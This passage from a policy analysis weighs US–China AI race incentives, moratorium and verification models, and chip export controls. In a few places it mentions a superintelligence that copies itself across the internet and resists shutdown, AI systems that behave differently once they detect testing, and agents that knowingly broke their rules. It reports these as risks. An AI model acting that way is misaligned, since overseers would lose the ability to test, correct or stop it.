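A smaller prize makes restraint easier. At W = 0.7, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty has a larger effect on the second threshold. At σ = 0.2, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 2.2. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in its formulas one of the two states always builds it, so σ measures how much luck determines the winner.

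The most generous assumption is that when both states pause, one still wins and its system is certain to be safe, so mutual pausing is worth 0.50 to each state. This is closer to careful development than to a ban. If a moratorium meant that neither state got the prize and each received 0, it would become stable only at a C of about 5.7.

A state that pauses alone also keeps an 18% chance of winning, and its victory would be safe. If that chance were zero, racing would be the better response to a racing rival however large C was, because pausing would do nothing to prevent the disaster. The earlier model of preemption under shared catastrophic risk leads to its pessimistic conclusion in the same way. The moratorium model is therefore good evidence that self-interest does not always favour a race, but its thresholds depend too heavily on these assumptions to serve as estimates.

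### The three risks of a race

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reaches a similar conclusion without equations. The first of its three risks is being overtaken, since at most one side can win a race and a government that starts one may lose it.

The second danger is war. Military AI would shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and might tempt a government to automate the launch of nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI capabilities are harder to measure than numbers of planes and missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. A state might also fear that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods, but even an unjustified fear could make a government quicker to attack.

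The third risk is loss of control. A superintelligent system could copy itself across the internet and resist attempts to switch it off. According to the article, people probably could not regain control of a system that capable.

Only the second and third risks, war and loss of control, give the rivals a common interest, because either one would harm both states. Being overtaken is bad for the loser but good for the winner, so that risk can encourage a confident state to race harder.

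States sometimes benefit from a rival's accidents, since a failed rocket or a flooded weapons factory weakens the rival and usually does not harm its enemies. An uncontrolled superintelligence would be different, because it would no longer serve the rival's government and would have no reason to stay within the rival's borders. The article concludes that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of AI, so every state has a reason to give away methods for keeping AI under control.

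The precedent is from the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which lock a nuclear weapon against unauthorised use. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so a better lock on a Soviet missile also protected Americans.

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security*, a 2025 commentary from the American think tank RAND, adds that earlier contact between experts helped the exchange with Moscow succeed. The United States did not achieve the same with China or Pakistan, partly because it lacked that history with them. American officials also feared that better locks on Pakistan's weapons would encourage it to keep them at higher readiness, which could have increased the overall danger.

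AI safety techniques raise that problem more often. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The method can make a model follow Communist Party ideology as easily as liberal values. Developers can also use a test of whether a model can help with hacking to train a model to do so. Research into the inner workings of models has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers short of chips.

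RAND concedes that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these techniques anyway, but thinks that even a few months' lead could be important. Donald Brennan, who edited another collection on arms control in 1961, sensibly proposed that a measure in such cases should remove more danger than it adds. The nuclear locks probably passed this test in the Soviet case. A method for controlling AI might pass or fail depending on how much it also improves the rival's systems.

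The lock precedent supports shared safety practice much better than it supports a moratorium. The United States gave up no weapons by sharing information about the locks, and it did not have to trust Soviet promises. If the Soviets had ignored the information, the United States would have been little worse off. But a state that stops developing AI while its rival secretly continues could lose a great deal.

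### Whether leaders believe in the danger

A shared danger can influence only the governments that believe in it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* itself predicts that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no concrete experience of it. It adds that this complacency has one advantage, because a government that does not believe in superintelligence is unlikely to start a war to prevent it.

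In the moratorium model, a mutual pause is much harder to sustain when leaders doubt the danger. Suppose a leader thinks racing is as fast as the model assumes but carries a 5% risk of disaster instead of 15%. With evenly matched states, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the harm from a disaster at which a mutual pause becomes stable rises from about 1.6 to 6.8. For a leader who puts the risk at 1%, it is about 38.

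Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger of AI has been rising. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity. They also note that President Biden ordered developers in October 2023 to share safety test results with the government, and that by May 2024 a group of countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

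These examples show that concern spread among researchers, voters and some governments, but they are weaker evidence about the people now in charge in Washington. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that the Trump administration dismissed federal AI staff in early 2025, including some who worked on safety, and finds that it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. Trump also rejected the slowdown that AI executives requested in September 2026. He may think the danger is small (a low C) or the prize is enormous (a high W). Both lead to the same choice in the model, so his decisions alone cannot show which he believes.

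China's position is harder to judge. The same article reports no clear public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" have constructed and promoted the story of such a race almost entirely by themselves. But a government that stays out of a race would be a willing partner in a moratorium only if it stayed out because it feared the technology. It might instead doubt that superintelligence is possible, or lack chips.

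There is some evidence of fear in China, though not from its top leaders. According to RAND, key staff at several Chinese institutions that work on AI safety have expressed concern about "shared planetary-scale risks" and support for international cooperation. Chinese companies are less cautious. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuing superintelligence, Roussel and colleagues report. None of this shows how Xi Jinping weighs the danger. The State Council has called for countries to assess AI risks together, but that could reflect either real alarm or a wish to lead the discussion.

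Defenders of the position can reply that beliefs can change quickly. The October 2023 order came seven months after the open letter. Evidence of misbehaviour is also becoming more concrete, and now includes official investigations of AI agents that knowingly broke the rules meant to limit them. A leader who finds superintelligence absurd may still fear an engineered epidemic, a danger they can understand without a new theory of machine minds. That more familiar danger is probably the better basis for negotiations about AI in science.

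### Whether each side expects to suffer

Leaders may believe in the danger and still expect it to fall on someone else. The moratorium model rules this out by giving both states the same harm from a disaster, C. If a government expected its country to suffer only a quarter of that harm, the disaster would have to be four times as bad to influence its decision as much as the full harm would.

A government's confidence in its own engineers has a stronger effect. Suppose it is certain that its own system would be safe and that only its rival's might escape control. With evenly matched states, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, racing alone is worth 0.82 to it and mutual pausing only 0.50, however large C is. If the rival races too, racing even looks like a precaution, because it lowers the chance that the rival's dangerous system comes first, from 82% to 50%.

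The strength of this objection depends on the danger. A cyber incident may harm only its victims, so a state that thinks its defences are good has little reason to make concessions. A contagious pathogen would threaten everyone, although a country with better hospitals and vaccines might expect to lose less. The objection is weakest for an uncontrolled superintelligence, which would harm everyone.

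A government would also find it difficult to justify confidence in its own engineers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that current AI systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. A system that passes every test may therefore behave differently in use. A government that had a reliable method of control would have a strong reason to give it to its rival, as Washington did with the nuclear locks. Sharing the method would remove the danger more surely than trying to win a close race, provided it did not also give the rival a large advantage.

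### Why rivals might race even if a moratorium could hold

The remaining objection applies even if both governments believe in the danger and expect to suffer from it. In the moratorium model, racing and pausing are both stable when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Two states that are already racing can therefore keep racing even though both know they would be better off if both paused, because neither wants to stop first. At C = 4, a state that pauses alone gets −0.31, compared with −0.18 if it continues.

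Roussel and colleagues accept this and say that diplomatic trust and signals of intent decide the outcome in that range. At C = 2, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to pause too. At C = 4, where the danger is greater, 31% is enough. A greater shared danger can therefore make up for a lack of trust, at least when both sides recognise it and each knows that the other does.

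The model treats the choice as a single decision, which its authors list among its limits. Real governments could pause in stages and see whether their rival follows, which would make going first less risky. Schelling and Halperin counted unilateral steps and unspoken understandings as arms control, along with negotiated agreements.

States could share safety research without waiting for a treaty. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doing so signals that a state wants to avoid a race. RAND recommends early meetings between American and Chinese experts because even meetings that produce no agreement give each side contacts on the other for when it later needs an agreement. Neither measure would prove that a rival had stopped training a forbidden system, so a moratorium would still need a way for each state to check on the other.

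## The case for keeping the lead and agreeing only on narrow matters

A moratorium requires a bigger sacrifice from the leading state than from its rival, because the leader gives up a position it already holds. Supporters of the third position conclude that the leading state should refuse broad limits, stay ahead, and make agreements with its rival only where it would give up little. This has roughly been American policy in 2026, and President Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have publicly defended it several times. Their statements are good evidence of what the government wants, but much weaker evidence that its reasoning is correct.

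### The American argument

In his Shenzhen speech of 19 November, Trump rejected "globalist regulation" and "anything to control or stifle SI" (short for superintelligence, his administration's name for AI in general). His stated reason, as reported by Interfax-Ukraine, was that he did not want to destroy the technology's enormous potential. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said that its "bad elements" needed very careful management, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Because "SI" is such a broad term, his refusal applies to protein-design tools as much as to frontier models.

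Trump had given a more strategic reason in an interview with Ross Douthat, which CBS News published on 8 November as *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). He said he did not mind guardrails but did not want rules to put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," he added, as quoted in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. When Douthat reminded him that some AI executives speak of a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity, Trump answered that China would have the technology anyway and that the risk was manageable, according to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*.

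Trump also wrongly claimed that China "has no guardrails". China issued rules on generative AI in 2023. The error matters because the fear of coming second depends on the belief that rules would slow only American companies.

On 20 November, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He saw no conflict between this and a promise to keep humans involved in major military operations. In a speech ten days earlier, he had supported a channel for incident alerts and an exchange of methods for testing models before release, but warned that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should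 stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Why a lead might make a state safer

People who make this argument assume somebody will build very powerful AI whatever the United States does. If so, American restraint would mainly affect who builds it first.

A large lead can give a developer time for safety work. A developer that is a year ahead of its nearest rival can spend six months testing a model and fixing its faults, and still release it first. This is the best reason for someone worried about AI safety to support Trump and Bessent's policy, though they do not quite make this argument themselves and talk instead about winning and defence.

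A lead could also help a state to defend itself. A government with the better model can look for flaws in the software of its banks and hospitals, and fix them before a weaker foreign model finds them. This argument is fairly convincing for cyber incidents but less so for an engineered epidemic, because a better American model might speed up work on a vaccine but would not stop a pathogen from spreading. A lead gives no direct protection against loss of control, since the leader's own system would be the most capable in the world and perhaps the hardest to control.

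If both states agreed to stop training models above a certain size and China secretly continued, the United States would lose its time for safety work and its defensive advantage, and might not find out until China was ahead. Holding back alone would then be worse than racing, as in the earlier illustration with a prize of 5.

The argument is weaker if China keeps its word. The United States would then have given up its lead, but it would also need one less, because an agreement that stopped both states would give both more time. The case against broad limits therefore depends mostly on the chance of undetected cheating, and would be much weaker if the monitoring could be trusted.

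Narrow agreements avoid most of this problem. If China failed to send a warning through an alert channel, the United States would be about as badly off as if the channel didn't exist. A state may also want people in charge of its weapons whatever its rival does. Exchanging testing methods is somewhat riskier because, as RAND points out, such tests can also help a rival improve its models.

Only one state at a time can follow this policy successfully. If Chinese leaders accepted the same reasoning, they would conclude that their safety depended on overtaking the United States, and would hurry to do so. The policy therefore works only if the state behind is content to stay there or is unable to catch up. The United States is using export controls to try to prevent China from catching up.

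### Chip export controls

Training and running large models takes thousands of specialised processors, and American companies design most of the best ones. The United States can slow a rival by barring those companies from selling to it. According to AsiaOne, the most advanced chip that Chinese customers can buy is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, and they need a licence for it.

Chinese companies could still use chips they could not buy through "remote access", in which a customer rents the computing power of chips in someone else's data centre. A company in Shanghai could, for example, run its work on processors in Malaysia that it could not have imported. American law on such arrangements was unsettled, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

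On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on remote access. Its stated purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The announcement does not mention AI safety (BIS, 2026). The rule was due to be published and take effect three days later.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company more than 12 million units of computing power (measured as "total processing performance"). That is roughly 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has about seven times as many chips. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and other countries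 under an American arms embargo, including Russia and Iran.

Several provisions make the rule hard to avoid. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, and that a data centre needs permission if it starts serving a Chinese company, even years after buying its chips. Operators that already provide this much access have 90 days to obtain a licence. If a data centre will not provide enough information about who owns its customers, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. The law firm Katten's summary, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), adds that the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for Chinese companies, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by hiring an intermediary.

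The rule excludes computing used only for commercial recommender systems, the programs that suggest products or videos. It is stricter on scientific work. A Chinese drug company that wanted to rent 1,000 H200s to model proteins would face the same licence requirement as a company building a chatbot.

American partners also face new restrictions. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, unless the recipient belongs to an American company that meets reporting requirements. Only the day before, Singapore had joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting sensitive technology, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Washington evidently wanted Singapore's cooperation but feared that chips sent there would end up serving Chinese companies.

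### China's calls for cooperation

Xi Jinping's public position sounds much friendlier to agreement. When he met Trump in Shenzhen, he called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state-run Global Times (2026). At a conference in Shanghai in July, he had asked for shared governance rules and technical standards (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

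None of these remarks includes an offer to slow Chinese development. Common standards could make AI safer without limiting how fast anyone builds it, and the State Council's targets for adopting AI suggest that Beijing wants to move quickly. China also has a reason to resist a cap, because the United States would stay ahead if both countries stopped where they are. Chinese leaders do not give this reason in the statements above, so it is an inference from their interests.

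China openly objects to the American controls. Global Times reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November rule. The newspaper also quoted He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, who said Washington needed to take concrete steps to address the "negative factors" it had introduced.

Both governments therefore favour cooperation that does not restrict their own programmes. The United States rejects global rules and wants to keep its advantage in chips, while China wants global rules and an end to that advantage. A broad agreement would require each to accept roughly what it now opposes.

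### Whether the United States spends its lead on safety

A state that uses its lead to improve safety has to let that lead shrink. It might delay a model to run more tests, or move researchers from building systems to checking them, while its rival catches up.

The American government had a clear opportunity in September 2026, when the AI executives asked for a slowdown. Trump instead said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). After meeting Xi later that month, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. This is close to the opposite of the argument about buying time, because a president who will not let the lead shrink cannot use it for safety work that slows development.

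Trump's domestic policy suggests the same priority. An order he signed in December 2025 directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, such as California's, in court, and asks his adviser David Sacks to prepare a single federal law to replace them. Lautier concludes that Trump accepts only guardrails that nobody has written yet, which is harsh but seems fair so far.

Some evidence points the other way. In the CBS interview, Trump objected to a *deep second* position, which leaves room for rules that shorten the lead but keep the United States first. He also said, after his party had lost both chambers of Congress, that he would work with Democrats on AI safety. Companies can use the time for testing without a government order, and the executives' request for a slowdown suggests that some of them would like to. But even with a national lead over China, American companies still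 face competition from each other.

This evidence covers what officials have said and ordered, mostly over a few months, not how laboratories use their time. It suggests that the present government does not treat the lead as time to work on safety. A different president might do so, as might this one after a serious accident.

### Whether chip controls damage trust or give bargaining power

American controls on chip exports could make a broad agreement harder by giving China a reason to doubt American motives. A cap on the computing power used to train models is one of the simplest limits two states could adopt. But China already suspects that AI rules are a way to hold it back. If the United States proposed a cap after years of restricting China's access to chips, China might well see it as a continuation of the same policy.

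The events of November 2026 are the best evidence that controls do not prevent rivals from agreeing on narrow matters. BIS released its rule three days before Trump and Xi met. China objected, but Xi still asked for coordination on safety, and Bessent returned with an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes, so the details come largely from Bessent. The agreement also requires very little trust, since neither state has to stop building anything. The episode provides almost no evidence about whether rivals competing over chips could agree on verified limits.

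Controls might even help produce a broader agreement if the United States offered to relax them in exchange for limits. In the illustration with a prize of 5, a state whose rival holds back gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Suppose access to American chips is worth 2 to China and ends as soon as China is found to be racing. If the United States holds back and would certainly detect a breach, China gets 2 by holding back and 1 by racing. The offer would not reduce the American temptation to race, however, so China would still need a way to check on the United States.

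Chips are also awkward to offer in exchange for an agreement, because a state that has received them can use them to race. Rented computing power would be safer, since the supplier can cut it off. The November rule may help, because it requires an American licence for large rentals and BIS reviews applications case by case. Washington could therefore grant access while China kept an agreement and withdraw it if China stopped complying.

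How much China would give up for such access is unclear. Its objections to the controls suggest that it wants them lifted. But Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for the H200 as Chinese companies try to build their own chips, which suggests that permission to buy second-tier American chips is not worth much to China. He added that the Chinese were "probably many years behind". If he is right, access to the best chips could still be valuable, though he has an obvious interest in saying that the controls work. An offer to relax the controls will be worth less as Chinese chips improve, and the controls give China a strong reason to improve its chips. The Zhengzhou cluster already runs on Chinese processors.

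The rule's legal basis is also weak. According to WilmerHale, BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. If a court ruled that BIS needed such a law, Washington would lose its controls on rentals and could no longer offer to relax them.

More importantly, the United States has not publicly offered this exchange. BIS says the rule is meant to close a gap in existing restrictions, and Bessent treats chip controls and the military agreement as separate matters. Until Washington names a limit on AI that it would accept in return for relaxing the controls, China has little reason to see them as anything but an attempt to keep it behind.

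## How the size of a lead and the number of rivals change the incentive to agree

A leading state gives up less by stopping when its lead is narrow, so it should be more willing to negotiate. But a narrow lead leaves it less time to react if its rival cheats, and may tempt both states to neglect safety. Researchers have built several formal models to work out these effects, but none measures the real American and Chinese programmes.

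### Danger in a close or crowded race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ (mu), and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

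A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, each loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill determines who wins, and a team gains little by skipping precautions.

How much risk the teams take depends on what they know:

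- If no team knows even its own capability, each chooses s = µ/(en), where n is the number of teams.
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take greater risks.
- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

(In each case s cannot exceed 1.) In the last case, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. For bitter enemies (e = 1) and µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

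| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. At µ = 8, for instance, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 1.6% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

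Surprisingly, the danger also tends to increase when rivals know more about each other. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach, and their model leaves out these effects.

Their highest-scoring team always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study two states and add luck. A state's chance of winning is

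P(win) = 1 / [1 + exp(−m × lead)]

where the lead is the difference between the two states' scores and m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning at m = 1 and an 88% chance at m = 10. Danger generally increases with m, because cutting a few corners then does more to improve a state's chances.

Luck also changes the effect of information. States compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but may abandon safety to get ahead when they learn they are close. In the main simulation, making both states' capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private when m is above about 6, and less dangerous when m is lower.

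Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build more missiles of its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate information might have prevented much of the rush. Accurate information had the opposite effect when the launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, showed Washington that a close rival was ahead and started the space race. The paper offers only one case for each combination of gap and information, so the history illustrates the model without really testing it.

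Neither model includes an agreement, but their results suggest that failing to agree does more harm in a close race, so both states have more to gain from a deal. They also suggest that verifying a deal carries a risk. Inspectors who confirm that a rival is obeying the rules may also reveal how close it is. If the agreement then collapsed, a decisive race could be more dangerous than it would have been without inspections. This is less of a worry in AI for science, where luck and slow experiments probably keep m low.

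A race with a clear leader can be more dangerous than a close one. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a moderately hostile or weak laggard will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile laggard will use it even while behind, so the shared danger falls if that laggard draws level. An American policy that kept China behind but still within reach could therefore increase the danger, if the two governments were hostile enough.

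### Why a leader might sign

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on AI chips that can prove how their owners use them, ask when two rivals would keep an agreement. They set the value of the agreement to each state at 1 and the value of winning a race at V. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If a state that cheats first has a probability p of winning the race that follows, and the race has a probability d of ending in catastrophe, cheating is worth

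V × (1 − d) × p

and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1. With V = 1.5 and d = 10%, a state would cheat only if it thought its chance of winning was above 74%. Aarne and Petrie consider this unlikely if monitors can discover cheating quickly.

The same test shows whether a state should sign in the first place, with p as its chance of winning if there is no agreement. For V = 1.5, it gives these results:

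| Leader's chance of winning without an agreement | Chance of catastrophe above which it should sign |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 70% | 5% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 26% |
| 100% | 33% |

An evenly matched state should sign even if it sees no danger, because a 50% chance of a payoff of 1.5 is worth less than a certain payoff of 1 from the agreement. Parity helps agreement most clearly by removing the hope of a monopoly, so neither state gives up much by stopping. If one state is behind, it could also offer the leader concessions that make the agreement worth more than 1 to the leader.

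These results depend heavily on the value of winning. At V = 3, even an evenly matched state would refuse the agreement unless it put the chance of catastrophe above a third. The results also assume that defeat is as bad as catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge is unrealistic. If defeat were worth 0.5 and there were no danger, an even chance of winning 1.5 would be worth as much as the agreement.

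The design of the agreement also affects p. If the chips only report what their owners do with them, a state that discovers cheating can start racing at once, which keeps the cheat's chance of winning close to 50%. If the chips instead block forbidden computations, a state that found a flaw in them could free its own chips while its rival's stayed locked, and might build up a large lead. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that agreements based on reporting would probably be more stable, unless a cheat could win or do catastrophic damage within hours. But reporting leaves both states with many unrestricted chips, so they could start a very fast race if the agreement failed.

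### How growing computing power shortens the time to respond

A leader that stops also needs to know how long it can stay ahead if its rival secretly continues. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates this response window, the time a state has to act before a breach becomes decisive.

In the paper's scenario, a follower is six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it learns from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and at first provides 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, there is less and less to learn as the follower approaches. With a gap G, a monthly diffusion rate δ and a constant speed a for the follower's own research, the follower catches up in

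T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. The full model lets the follower's research speed up over time, and the answer is 12 months. A six-month lead therefore buys a year.

This partly supports the argument for keeping a lead. If the leader paused alone for 12 months and worked on safety, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 80% to 29%. If both states paused for 12 months, it would fall only slightly further, to 27%. But a joint pause can last longer, and after 24 months the risk would be down to 7%. All these figures assume that the first country to finish the race also ends the danger from the other. If it does not, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

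During a joint pause, both states stop improving their AI but keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so the later a secret project starts, the more computing power it has and the faster it catches up, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

To see when this would undermine an agreement, the paper assigns each state 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances without an answer from its rival, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. Monitors would discover a secret project at an average rate of m times a month. Over a response window of w months, their chance of discovering it is 1 − exp(−mw), and a state is better off honest if

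m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383/w

Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing and loses 27 for each unit of m, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
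| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months after 18.9 months. After that, enough monitoring could still deter cheating, but the burden on each country would outweigh the benefit of the pause. By month 24, each would get only 0.70 from the pause and would prefer the 1.0 it gets from racing.

Even at the start, the least monitoring that deters cheating would detect only 32% of secret projects in time. That is enough for a state that decides by average outcomes, but a nervous government might want a much higher rate. Raising it to 90% would take about six times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for in this example.

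Several changes would move the date:

| Change to the scenario | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both states do the same amount of safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

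Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause less dangerous, so both states have more to lose by ending it. The 31.8-month figure is a limit of the model, because the planned pause lasts 36 months and a state that began cheating after month 31.8 would not have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

These dates come from scenario inputs and do not estimate how long a real agreement would last. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. With the scenario's own, higher risk of catastrophe, the agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let its rival advance than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone.

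The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. In the scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the leader during the pause, but the leader would restart on schedule and still finish first. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout, so the model can show that an agreement could hold, but not that two rivals would reach it.

The direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates. If computing power keeps growing during a pause, a secret project will need less time. A limit on new chips would slow this down, but AI for science makes such a limit harder for states to accept. Governments are building large computing clusters for research, such as the one in Zhengzhou. A state could expand these clusters openly during a pause and later use them to train a frontier model. Gan does not discuss scientific clusters, but the reasoning applies to any chips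 capable of such training. Competition in AI for science could therefore weaken an agreement on frontier AI even if every scientist obeyed the rules.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

A follower with as much computing power as the leader can catch up mostly through its own research, which does not slow as the gap closes. Gan finds that such a follower, still six months behind, would need only 4.4 months to catch a leader that has halted. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main scenario. An agreement could not start at the original cost, but could at half that cost, because the states would then need a window of only 3.45 months.

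If the rivals also have equal capabilities, a rival that cheats is ahead from the first day. Whether an agreement can hold then depends on how large a lead is needed to decide the contest. The agreement can last until month 12.4 if a 12-month lead is decisive, but it cannot start if a six-month lead is enough.

An agreement can last longer when the states have equal prospects, which is the opposite of the effect of equal computing power. In the main scenario, each state would get half the control over the future if both raced. If the leader expected 60% instead, the follower would gain less from pausing and more from cheating, and the agreement could last only until month 2.9. Gan treats prospects and computing power separately, although in practice a state with more chips would probably expect to win more.

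Parity therefore makes an agreement more attractive to sign but harder to keep. Which effect matters more depends on the type of agreement. Incident alerts don't require time to respond to a violation, so parity probably helps or makes no difference. With a verified limit on development, the shorter time to respond is a serious problem unless monitoring is cheap and quick.

Some bargains may be most likely to succeed when the leader is only moderately ahead. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) examine a deal in which the laggard gives up one dangerous line of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that, when the rewards for being first are high, this deal can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A leader that is far ahead has little reason to offer anything, and a laggard that has almost caught up would presumably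 rather try to win. AI for science could be part of what the leader shares. For example, the United States might offer China access to models for designing drugs or materials if China accepted limits on frontier AI, though models that could also help to design weapons would be a poor choice.

The evidence on where the United States and China fall on this scale is mixed. In early 2025, users rated the two countries' best chatbots similarly, but Treasury Secretary Bessent says Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If both are right, China looks more like the follower in Gan's main scenario than an equal, and a verified pause would be easier to keep now than after China catches up in chips.

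American chip controls could lengthen the response window, but only slightly. In the model, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds about 1.5 months to its catch-up time. Halving diffusion adds about 2.9 months, which suggests protecting frontier secrets would help more. The model leaves out any mistrust these measures might cause.

### Three or more states

If two of three states hold back from racing, the third can benefit from their restraint without joining them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three equal states each get 1 if all hold back. If any race, the winner gets 1.5 and the losers get 0. Each state that races adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, which would leave everyone with 0. If all three race, each can expect 1.5 × 0.7 ÷ 3 = 0.35. If only one races, it has no rival to beat and the chance of catastrophe falls from 30 to 10 percent, so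 it can expect 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, which is more than the 1 it would get by holding back too.

The outsider's best choice depends on what the other two would do if it stayed out. If they would still hold back, staying out is worth 1.35 and it should not join. If they would start racing again, staying out is worth only 0.35 and it should join. An agreement that takes effect only when every state able to race has signed therefore gives each of them a reason to sign. It also lets each of them block the agreement or demand large concessions for joining.

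With the same numbers, two states in a race without an outsider would each expect 1.5 × 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.6. Universal restraint would therefore gain each state 0.4 over racing when there are two states, and 0.65 when there are three. Extra rivals make an agreement more valuable but also more fragile. If each state independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of a state's partners keep theirs is 90% with one partner, 81% with two and 66% with four.

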